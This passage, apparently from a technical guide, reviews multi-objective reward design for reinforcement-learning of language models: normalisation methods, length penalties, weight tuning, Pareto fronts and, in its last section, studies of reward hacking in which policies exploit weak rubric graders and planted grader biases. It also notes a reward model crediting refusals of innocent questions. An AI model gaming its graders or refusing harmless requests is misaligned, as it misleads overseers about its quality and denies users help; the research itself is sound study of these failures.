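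Liu and colleagues also trained three models on maths problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
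| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GRPO and GDPO both shortened the answers drastically and lost accuracy on AIME, but GDPO lost less. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Across all five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one.

The training curves for the smallest model show that it learned the easy objective first. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length score was nearly perfect after about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Under GDPO, correctness then recovered and kept improving. Under GRPO, correctness started to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch became much longer even though the average length score stayed almost perfect.

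On programming problems, Liu and colleagues used three rewards: the share of tests passed, a length reward and a reward for code that runs without errors. The two methods had about the same pass rates. GDPO produced fewer over-length responses on all four benchmarks (15.8% against 19.3% on CodeContests, for example) and slightly fewer programs that failed to run.

### Lowering a weight or adding a gate

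A developer who thinks brevity has cost too much accuracy would naturally lower its weight. Liu and colleagues tried four weights on the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping correctness at 1. They then repeated the runs with a gated reward, in which only correct answers could earn the length point. These are the AIME results with GDPO:

| Length weight | Accuracy, plain | Over-length, plain | Accuracy, gated | Over-length, gated |
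|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With the plain reward, cutting the weight by three quarters raised accuracy by 1.6 points, or about half a problem. The share of over-length answers rose noticeably only when the weight reached 0.25. Liu and colleagues conclude that weights don't reliably express priorities when one objective is much easier than the other.

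The indifference test suggests a simpler explanation. Even at a weight of 0.25, going over the limit raises the expected reward only on a problem where the extra length adds more than 25 percentage points to the chance of being right. (This is approximate for GDPO, which applies the weights after normalisation.) On average, extra length seems to add far less than that, since the gated runs were only about 2 to 5 points more accurate. Short answers therefore earned more reward on most problems under all four weights, and the policy kept its answers short. The sweep did not go down to weights around 0.05, where the two objectives would have competed closely.

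With the gate, a short answer earns a(1 + w) on average and a long one still earns b. At a weight of 1, the long answer therefore scores higher on average if it more than doubles the chance of being correct, which seldom happens on easy problems but can on hard ones. If the chance rises from 10% to 40%, the short answer scores higher under the plain reward at the same weight, by 1.1 to 0.4, but the long answer scores higher under the gated reward, by 0.4 to 0.2.

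At weight 1, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%. Over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Lowering the gated reward's weight further did not improve accuracy, and almost a third of answers were then too long. With GRPO, the same gate at weight 1 gave 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% over-length answers, so separate normalisation did help here. Liu and colleagues averaged their tool-calling results over five runs but mention no repeated runs for maths, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

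Length gates sometimes need a lower limit as well as an upper one. A model can cover more of an image by writing longer captions, or avoid errors by writing shorter ones. Ye and colleagues therefore count the score for language quality only when the caption's length, relative to a reference caption, falls between two limits.

### When one violation outweighs a correct answer

Separate normalisation makes rare failures expensive. Suppose 15 of 16 responses stay within the length limit and one goes over. The mean length score is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the violator's advantage on length is

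(0 − 0.9375) / 0.25 = −3.75

and each of the others gets +0.25. If half the group is correct, correctness adds 0.97 to a correct response and subtracts 0.97 from a wrong one. With equal weights, a correct answer that runs one token over the limit ends up at −2.78, and a wrong answer within the limit at −0.72. Training then pushes down the correct answer almost four times as hard as the wrong one. Ordinary GRPO would treat them alike, at −0.85 each, because both total one point.

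This is useful if the violation is serious, such as revealing a password, but harmful if the violation is trivial or the grader is mistaken. A grader that wrongly fails one good response in 16 will produce this pattern repeatedly. In the example, lowering the length weight to 0.25 brings the correct violator to about +0.03. A developer could also set a minimum for the standard deviation.

He et al. describe the same problem for continuous scores. Once a policy has mastered an objective, its scores may vary by only 0.05 either way, without any meaningful difference between responses. GDPO turns this variation into advantages of up to 1.41, comparable to those from a real difference on an objective the policy is still learning.

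### How a length penalty can push down correct answers

In another stage of the Metis training, Vollmer's reward gives wrong answers 0. A correct answer earns 1 if it is no longer than the median correct answer in its group, and 0.5 if it is longer. The reward seems harmless as written, because every correct answer earns more than every wrong one.

Let p be the share of the group that is correct, and suppose half of the correct answers are short. The group's mean reward is

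p · (½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5) = 0.75p

A long correct answer has a negative advantage when its reward of 0.5 is below this mean, which happens once p exceeds two thirds. In a group of 16, that takes at least 11 correct answers. With 12 correct, the mean is 0.5625. The rewards for short correct answers are then 0.4375 above the mean, those for long correct answers are 0.0625 below it, and those for wrong answers are 0.5625 below it.

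For a penalty λ and a share q of correct answers that are short, the general condition is

p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q))

With a penalty of 0.1 and half the correct answers short, the threshold rises to about 95%. If every answer is correct, any penalty makes the long answers less likely. As the policy improves, more groups cross the threshold, so a fixed penalty makes more and more correct long answers less likely.

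Vollmer saw a decline that fits this account. The model's score on the graduate-level science questions fell from 43.9% at step 40 to 34.3% at step 78. By then, groups averaged about 57% correct, and the easier ones were past two thirds. The proposed fix is one line of code that raises any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero. Three later models in the project trained with this fix, but Vollmer never repeated the declining run with it, so there is no direct evidence that it would have prevented the drop.

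The gated reward of Liu and colleagues can also give long correct answers a negative advantage. At a length weight of 1, short correct, long correct and wrong answers earn 2, 1 and 0, in the same proportions as 1, 0.5 and 0. If half the correct answers are short, the advantage under GRPO again turns negative once more than two thirds of all answers are correct. At a weight of 0.25 that threshold rises to 89%, which may partly explain why over-length answers under gated GRPO rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. Normalising the rewards separately, as GDPO does, doesn't remove the effect. With 12 of 16 answers correct and six of those short, GDPO gives the long correct ones an advantage of about −0.19 before the batch step.

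### Adjusting for correlation and for progress

The variance of a total reward is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so one reward on a large scale can dominate it. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance. The paper's method keeps GRPO's numerator, the total minus the group mean, but divides it by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. This divisor is √3, or about 1.7, for three unrelated rewards and 3 for three that always agree. Groups in which the objectives move together therefore get smaller advantages.

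Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards. The weights were 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution, 0.25 for running without errors, and less for the others, such as syntax and speed. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate over four benchmarks at every size. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 51.5%, against 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. On the LeetCode problems, it passed 24.1%, against GRPO's 15.8%, but fewer of its programs ran without errors (80.7% against 85.5%). On tool calling, it beat GRPO by about 2.7 points with two models.

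CorrGRPO changes only how much each prompt counts in the update, which may be less than a developer would expect from its name. Its numerator is still the plain weighted total, so a reward on a large scale still dominates the comparison between responses to one prompt. Like GRPO without the standard deviation, it also gives small advantages to groups whose totals barely differ.

He and colleagues' method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), changes the weights during training. In their tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format score was only starting to rise. SAW moves weight toward the objective with more room to improve, which it identifies by a higher *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Suppose correctness averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and format averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4.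 Their coefficients are 0.1 and 2. SAW makes the weights proportional to these coefficients, so format gets about 95% of the weight.

The gains from SAW were small. Tool-calling accuracy on the smaller model went from 32.6% to 33.5% when He and colleagues added SAW to GRPO, and from 33.8% to 34.0% when they added it to GDPO. On the larger model the gains were 0.1 and 1.0 points. Scores for summaries of Reddit posts rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. SAW adds less than 3% to training time, whereas a rival method that compares the gradients of the objectives adds about 160% to 190%. He and colleagues tested SAW with only two objectives.

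SAW is a poor choice for a safety rule that the policy already follows 99% of the time. The rule's coefficient of variation would be about 0.1, so alongside a helpfulness score with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, it would get only 14% of the weight. Its weight would stay near that level until violations became more common. An objective that the policy almost never achieves would get nearly all the weight, even if the task were impossible. Developers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but it is better to leave safety rules out of the scheme.

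Other methods adjust weights more simply. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reduces the influence of objectives the policy has already mastered. An exponent controls the strength of this reduction, and setting it to zero makes the method the same as GDPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* raises one weight on a schedule. Knox and colleagues would allow a collision penalty to start low, so that an unskilled driver doesn't learn to stay parked, provided it rises to its true value as the driving improves. It is sensible to require any changing weight to reach its true value in this way, but SAW doesn't meet this requirement because its final weights depend on whatever spread remains in the scores.

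### A routine for tuning and logging

These experiments suggest a fairly cheap routine.

1. **Price the weights.** Put every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and work out the indifference point for each pair of objectives that can conflict. Show the result to someone who knows the task, as a sentence such as "we would accept 25 more wrong answers in 100 to keep every answer under the limit".

2. **Measure the starting policy.** Sample groups of responses to a few hundred training prompts. For each objective, record the mean, the spread within groups, the share of groups with no spread and the correlation with every other objective. Multiply each weight by its spread to see which objective will have the most influence on the first updates.

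3. **Run the advantage code on invented groups.** Useful cases are a group where everything is correct, one with a single violator, one where the objectives cancel, and one where three quarters of the answers are correct but half of those are long. If a response that should become more likely gets a negative advantage, fix the reward or the normalisation before paying for a training run.

4. **Vary weights by large factors.** Try 1, 0.25 and 0.05 before 1, 0.75 and 0.5. If the indifference points show that every value favours the same behaviour, change the values or add a gate. Repeat the most promising settings with different random seeds, and include one run on the main objective alone, as Lu and Jiang did, to see what the other objectives cost.

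5. **Log each objective separately at every step.** Record the raw score as well as the share of the advantage that comes from it. Averages aren't enough, since the longest responses in the GRPO maths run grew while the mean length score hardly moved. Track the average advantage of long correct answers too, and split all the figures by type of prompt.

6. **Compare the logs with a held-out test.** Verma describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and advises checking the separate reward components first when this happens. The test has to be large enough to trust. In one of Verma's comparisons, the ranking of the models changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

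7. **Keep the earlier checkpoints.** Vollmer's storage system automatically deleted the versions from steps 40 and 50, before the decline, and the next stage of training had to learn from the weaker version from step 78.

8. **Write down every change of weight and the reason for it.** After the last change, evaluate the policy on prompts that played no part in the tuning.

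## Measuring the trade-offs and choosing among them

The weights determine how much of one objective a model may give up for another, but measuring how much it actually has to give up takes several training runs.

### Mapping the front

The developer trains the same starting model on the same prompts under several reward settings. Some runs should reward a single objective, to find out how high each score can go, and the others should combine the objectives. The developer then scores every finished policy and the starting model on held-out prompts and plots the results with one objective on each axis.

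The next step is to discard every policy that another one dominates. The remaining policies approximate the Pareto front. The exchange rate between two neighbouring policies is the loss on one objective divided by the gain on the other. If one policy scores 80% on correctness and 50% on brevity, and the next scores 78% and 60%, moving to the second policy loses 0.2 points of correctness for each point of brevity gained.

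Evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced results. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) cites this 1997 finding from the optimisation literature. It therefore makes sense to start with a few weight settings and add more where the plot has a gap. If no weight fills the gap, it may be a concave region, which requires a different aggregation rule. A difference between two policies does not justify discarding either one if it is no larger than the variation between random seeds.

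### Factual support against coverage

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to stop making unsupported claims in long answers without learning to say less. They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to answer from. For each model, they varied only the reward between runs.

The rewards combine four quantities. G is 0 if any sentence in the answer is unsupported or contradicted, and 1 otherwise. C measures how much of a prompt-specific rubric the answer covers. Required points earn up to 0.8, and optional points earn up to 0.2 more once the answer covers all the required ones. Two language models wrote each rubric independently, and another merged their lists. F is the number of supported sentences, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model.

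| Name used here | Reward |
|---|---|
| Support only | G |
| Support and generic detail | G + 0.1 · log(1 + F) + 0.1 · W |
| Support and rubric | 0.5 · G + 0.5 · C |
| Three-part | 0.5 · G + 0.4 · C + 0.1 · W |
| Rubric only | C |

In the results table below, the first three columns of figures are averages over four tests of factual writing. The last two come from tasks unlike the training prompts: CL-bench, which tests whether a model can apply information from a supplied document, and creative writing, where a judge compares each response with a fixed baseline.

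| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Qwen, support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, support and generic detail | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Qwen, support and rubric | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
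| Qwen, three-part | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen, rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek, before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek, support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek, support and generic detail | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek, support and rubric | 49.9% | 45.7% | 17.3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek, three-part | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 9.5% | 5.8% |
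| DeepSeek, rubric only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 9.2% | 5.6% |

Rewarding support alone made both models give less information. DeepSeek wrote fewer than half as many factual sentences, and its coverage fell by more than half. In early runs, its answers shrank within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

Qwen's loss of coverage is less clear than the average suggests. About 70% of it comes from one test, in which the model writes about people from memory. On that test, its coverage fell below 5% under every reward, including the one for coverage alone. On the other three tests, rewarding support alone lowered Qwen's coverage only from about 48% to 43%. DeepSeek's coverage fell on all four tests.

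Rewarding only the rubric had the opposite effect. Coverage reached its highest level, and the share of fully supported answers fell to 9.7% for Qwen and 14.9% for DeepSeek. Part of this drop occurs because a single unsupported sentence makes the whole answer fail G. If 93% of sentences are supported, independently of each other, a 12-sentence answer is fully supported 42% of the time and a 36-sentence answer only 7% of the time. These figures are close to Qwen's results for the two extreme rewards. Wang and colleagues also report that the support rate for individual claims changed much less during Qwen's training than the other two measures. A developer should therefore decide whether the harm comes from each false sentence or from any answer that contains one, since the same policy can score very differently on the two measures.

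On support and coverage, Qwen's three-part reward dominates the starting model and the support-and-rubric reward, so a developer can discard those two. Compared with rewarding support and generic detail, the three-part reward raises coverage by 8.1 points and lowers support by 3.5. Rewarding the rubric alone raises coverage by another 4.7 points but lowers support by a further 17.6, which is almost nine times as much support lost per point of coverage gained.

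Only the three-part reward improved both models over their starting points in all four of support, coverage, CL-bench and creative writing. It is a hybrid reward because one of its parts, W, is a preference judgement. Shifting a tenth of the weight from coverage to W raised Qwen's creative-writing win rate from 18.0% to 29.2%. This gain is less surprising because the creative-writing test is also a preference judgement.

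Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the graders sometimes disagreed widely. On one test, the two graders put the untrained Qwen's coverage at 82% and 36%. The large changes at the two extremes are credible, but the exact ranking of the mixed rewards is not. Wang and colleagues also advise against multiplying coverage by support, which would act as a gate, but they give no figures for such a reward.

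### Real conflicts and poorly trained runs

A plot can show a trade-off that better training would remove. The most direct evidence of this is another policy, trained from the same model on the same prompts and rewards, that does better on both objectives. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trained with one reward for correct science answers and another for the required format. GRPO on the summed rewards reached 67.9% accuracy and 74.1% correct format on the ScienceQA test. The paper's own method reached 69.9% and 95.3%, so the model could make fewer formatting errors without losing accuracy.

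A second check is to compare two runs that differ only in the weight on one objective. If training found the best policy for each weighted sum, the run with the higher weight would score at least as high on that objective, averaged over the training prompts. If it scores lower by more than the variation between seeds, the problem lies in the training. The developer can then train for longer, change the learning rate or fix the normalisation before drawing any conclusion about the objectives.

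Before training, the developer can check for conflict between two objectives by counting how often their scores rank a pair of the starting model's responses the same way. For unrelated objectives, this happens about half the time. On a set of assistant prompts, Lee and colleagues found 26% agreement between harmlessness and helpfulness, so improving one score usually meant lowering the other. They found about 44% agreement between summary quality and faithfulness, so there was little conflict to map, and the trained policies produced many dominated points. This check covers only responses the starting model already writes, so it can miss a better kind of answer that training might find.

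Some apparent conflicts come from a faulty reward model. The harmlessness reward model in that experiment gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Another harmlessness model, which was not used in training, penalised the same refusals. So part of the measured conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness was a scoring error, which no choice of weights could fix. Reading some responses from each end of the front is an easy way to find such errors.

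### Penalising length when the task needs long reasoning

GDPO's length limit lowered accuracy on competition maths, and a more recent experiment showed a similar loss when models answer questions about long documents. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 such questions, then applied reinforcement learning, using the share of rubric criteria that an answer passed as the reward. They tested the model on CL-bench, which counts a task as solved only if the answer passes every criterion.

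| Training | CL-bench accuracy | Median reasoning, in tokens | Median answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 22.8% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Rubric reward | 24.6% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| Rubric reward with a length penalty | 20.9% | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Half rubric reward, half bonus for passing everything | 22.8% | 14,398 | 2,116 |

The rubric reward raised accuracy but made the reasoning and answers longer. The model also failed the criteria against invented content about 2% more often. Wu and colleagues suspected that it was writing more to satisfy more criteria, so they penalised long reasoning. The penalty started at 8,000 tokens and grew steadily until the reward reached zero at 16,000.

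Accuracy fell by 3.7 points, to below its level before reinforcement learning. With 1,899 tasks, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point, so the drop is probably not due to chance in the test, although each reward had only one run. The median length of the reasoning fell to half the length at which the penalty began. Neither 4,000 nor 7,000 tokens of reasoning incurred any penalty, so the reasoning became shorter than the penalty required. This is probably because updates against long reasoning on hard prompts also shortened reasoning on other prompts.

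Before this training, the median length was close to 8,000 tokens, so the penalty applied to a large share of responses. It also made a correct answer worthless if the reasoning took 16,000 tokens. On tasks like these, a penalty on reasoning falls mainly on the problems that need the most work. A developer who wants to limit reasoning length should first measure how long the reasoning behind correct answers is, then start the penalty above most of those lengths.

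The penalty was also a poor fit for the original complaint. Users see invented content in the answer, which had grown by 72%, but the penalty applied to the reasoning. A limit on the answer alone would have been more direct, though Wu and colleagues didn't test one. They also tried only one penalty setting, so the experiment gives only one point on the front between length and accuracy. The last row of the table shows that more reasoning doesn't always help, since the longest reasoning brought no gain over fine-tuning.

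### One policy for many weightings

Training a separate policy for every setting of the weights soon takes a lot of compute. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, eleven runs of a 7-billion-parameter model took 102 GPU hours. A developer can instead train one policy to follow weights given in the prompt, then trace a front by changing those weights.

Such a policy needs practice on many weightings, and the results depend on which ones. Suppose 10% of the training weightings are hard to serve well. A change that gains one point of reward on the other 90% and loses one point on the hard ones still raises the average by 0.8, so training will favour it. Lee and colleagues found that practising mostly on balanced weights was the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness. Their algorithm, MAESTRO, adjusts the mix of weightings as it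 trains:

1. It draws eight prompts and picks weights for each from a distribution that starts out uniform. It puts the weights at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and samples a response.

2. It scores each response on every objective and converts each score into roughly the share of the batch that the response beats. This keeps an objective with large raw numbers from dominating. A response that beats 90% of the batch on harmlessness and 30% on helpfulness gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

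3. It shifts the distribution toward the weightings with low totals.

4. It draws 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, samples responses and updates the policy on the weighted sum of the raw scores. The update uses PPO, an older relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of with a group of responses.

5. It returns to the first step and continues through the training prompts once.

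Lee and colleagues measured the fronts by *hypervolume*, the area (or volume, with three objectives) that a set of policies dominates above a fixed reference point. A larger value means the front reaches further or covers more of the range. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO averaged 10.6 over five seeds, and the best competing method in the table averaged 9.5. On humour and helpfulness, the averages were 8.9 and 7.0. On summaries, where the objectives hardly conflicted, the two best methods tied. In the plots, MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded that of the eleven separate runs and used 9 GPU hours instead of 102. MAESTRO also stayed ahead when the scores came from reward models not used in training.

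In the third step, a low total can mean either that the policy needs more practice on a weighting or that the objectives conflict there and no policy could do much better. Extra practice is wasted in the second case. Because the policy trains on weighted sums, the method also cannot reliably reach concave parts of the front.

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the weights in the prompt. Its method, Multi-Objective Control, trains on 11 fixed weightings and adds a penalty when the average rescaled scores are too far from the requested weights. Each update balances this penalty against the weighted reward to improve both where possible. The method's hypervolume was 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for separate runs, and 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.0. But the separate runs covered only five weightings, which tends to reduce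 their hypervolume. In a test on another model, removing the penalty cut the hypervolume from 10.9 to 6.3 and made the outputs follow the requested order of weights much less closely.

That penalty applies to scores above the target as well as below it. This may be acceptable for humour, since a user can want less of it, but it would be a mistake for correctness, where a low weight should mean accepting errors when something else matters more, not aiming for them.

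### Merged models and combined policies

Another way to save runs, called Rewarded Soups, is to train one model per objective and average their parameters. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each parameter of the merged model is 0.7 times its value in the first model plus 0.3 times its value in the second. The models must share the same architecture and starting point, and training doesn't test whether the merged model behaves as intended. A variant called Bone Soups trains the original models on uneven mixtures of the objectives and corrects for this when merging. It was usually the strongest competitor to MAESTRO in Lee and colleagues' tests, though it took about twice as much training. However, its front collapsed at some training mixtures, including the one its inventors recommend.

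Liang and colleagues combine policies while the model generates text. Their method, PRISM, uses one shared model with a separate learned prefix for each reward, plus a prefix trained on responses that fail any of the rewards. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens once with each prefix. PRISM sums the reward prefixes' scores using the chosen weights, subtracts a small multiple of the failure prefix's scores, and samples from the result. Suppose the correctness prefix scores token A 2 points above token B, the format prefix scores B 3 points above A, and the other prefixes score them equally. With weights of 0.55 on correctness and 0.25 on format, A's combined score is 0.35 higher than B's, so A has a 59% chance of being sampled when the choice is between the two. Swapping those weights lowers the chance to 24%.

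During training, PRISM samples from this combined policy, computes a group-relative advantage for each reward, and updates each reward's prefix along with the shared model. It trains the failure prefix separately, without changing the shared model.

PRISM's gains were large where the model initially could not follow the required format. With the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PRISM produced correct, properly formatted answers to 68.5% of ScienceQA questions, compared with 58.0% for GDPO. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM led the best competing method by 0.1 points. On tool calling, it beat GDPO by 1.3 points on one accuracy measure and trailed it by 0.2 points on a stricter one.

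Liang and colleagues tested the adjustable weights at only three settings. Raising a weight raised the matching score each time. In one example, the setting that favoured format produced a well-formatted request to the wrong tool, one that looks up film times, when the user had asked to buy tickets. Generating a response with three reward prefixes took about 5% longer, although the total computation grows with each added reward.

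PRISM has the most relevant evidence for developers using checked objectives, because its science and tool-calling experiments used rules to score correctness and format, and one also rewarded longer reasoning. Both methods that put weights in a language model's prompt used only learned scorers: preference reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality, and classifiers for humour and faithfulness. The tests of merged models in these papers used the same kinds of scorer. None of this shows how well a weight in the prompt would control performance on a pass-or-fail test that the policy rarely passes. Until someone tests that, these methods are best used to find promising settings, and the developer should confirm the chosen one with a separate run.

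### Choosing a point

The developer should start by setting minimum acceptable levels before anyone looks at the plot, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the best-looking policy achieved. A minimum can come from a legal duty, the performance of the system already in use, or an expert's judgement of how many errors are tolerable. A policy passes only if its score exceeds the minimum by more than the measurement error. If no policy passes, the developer should improve the training or the graders, or not release the model.

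To choose among the policies that pass, a developer can compare what is gained and lost in moving from one policy to its neighbour. Suppose a developer using Wang and colleagues' DeepSeek results requires at least 35% of answers to be fully supported and coverage no lower than before training. Only the policies trained with the support-and-rubric and three-part rewards pass. Choosing the three-part policy would give up 11.7 points of support for gains of 0.4 points in coverage, 2 points on CL-bench and 3 points in creative-writing wins. With about 250 questions per test, the coverage gain is too small to be reliable. The support-and-rubric policy is the better choice for an assistant that answers from legal documents, but the three-part policy might be better for a general writing assistant.

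Engineers can measure these rates, but they have no special authority to decide how much detail to give up to avoid a false statement. Specialists in the field should set limits on harmful errors. The person responsible for the product should then choose among the policies that meet those limits, together with representatives of the people who will rely on the answers. The same people should decide how much safety to give up for fewer needless refusals.

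Developers can leave some of the choice to individual users. For example, a policy that takes weights in its prompt could let each user set the balance between brevity and detail. The developer must then check that every setting on offer meets the minimums, and prevent users from typing in other weights. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the model answered a question about hunting with a list of animals at one extreme, added advice on licences in the middle, and refused to answer at the other extreme.

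*Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a small model to predict the weights for each prompt. The model learns from answers that people preferred, treating an objective as more important if the preferred answer scored higher on it. But the zero point of a preference reward model's scores is arbitrary. If an answer scores 2 on one reward model and 1 on another, the formula that turns scores into weights (at its simplest setting) gives 73% and 27%. Adding 3 to every score from the second reward model changes none of its predictions about preferences, yet the weights become 12% and 88%. Predicted weights may be a convenient default for matters of style, but they shouldn't decide trade-offs for which someone is accountable.

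The record of the decision should let a later reader reconstruct it. It should include the scores and uncertainty for every policy considered, the versions of the graders and test prompts, the minimums and their sources, and the names of the people who made the choice. It should also state the accepted trade-off in plain words, such as "we gave up 3 points of win rate in creative writing to keep 12 more answers in 100 free of unsupported claims". It should list what would reopen the decision, such as a new starting model, a corrected grader or a use that the original group did not consider.

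## How models exploit these rewards and how to detect it

A grader produces every score used to compare policies, and a policy in training has many thousands of chances to find answers that score better than they deserve. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. With several stated objectives, it can happen in three ways. First, the grader can credit something that isn't in the response, which is the only one of the three problems that a better grader helps with. Second, the grader can judge every criterion correctly while the criteria leave out something important. Third, developers can add a signal that outweighs an older one that had been holding back a bad behaviour.

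### False credit from the grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against one grader and checked its grades with stronger graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses from regular checkpoints on the same rubrics, but its grades were not part of the training reward.

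The table compares the graders with the panel's majority on responses from the untrained model. The figures are shares of all verdicts.

| Grader and field | Agreement | False credit | Missed credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

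Even with 82.9% agreement, nearly a third of the credit the weak grader gave was wrong before training began. The untrained model met only about 29% of the medical rubrics by weight, so the grader gave it roughly 22 points of deserved credit and 10 points of undeserved credit.

The study's main measure, the *exploitation rate*, covers only credit that the policy has just gained. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous checkpoint, and computed

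(weight of those that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all of them)

If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all the panel models reject the same four, the false-credit rate is 40%. This measure tends to understate false credit, because a criterion isn't counted as falsely credited if even one panel model approves it.

With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak medical grader about as much, at rates that also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

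The share of new credits given in error can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the grader. Once real improvement runs out, genuine new credits become rare, so a constant number of grading errors makes up a larger share of the total. The fall in measured quality is stronger evidence of exploitation. On HealthBench, the score of the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

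Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In 35%, the grader credited something the response had only implied or had left out. In 29%, the response covered the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in almost the same proportions. Both graders made them even though their prompt included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part was missing. A developer could require the grader to quote the passage that meets each part before giving a verdict, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

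How soon a policy starts exploiting a grader's weakness depends partly on what good answers already look like. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in the reward for a small Qwen3 model. One grader scored each response on its rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

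The policy was quicker to exploit features that often appeared in good answers early in training. On health questions, it began exploiting blessings, which had been about equally common in good and bad answers, by step 68. It didn't exploit self-praise, which had been less common in good answers, until step 460. Despite this delay, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

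### Qualities missing from the rubric

In the medical run with the strong grader, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel models to compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
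|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
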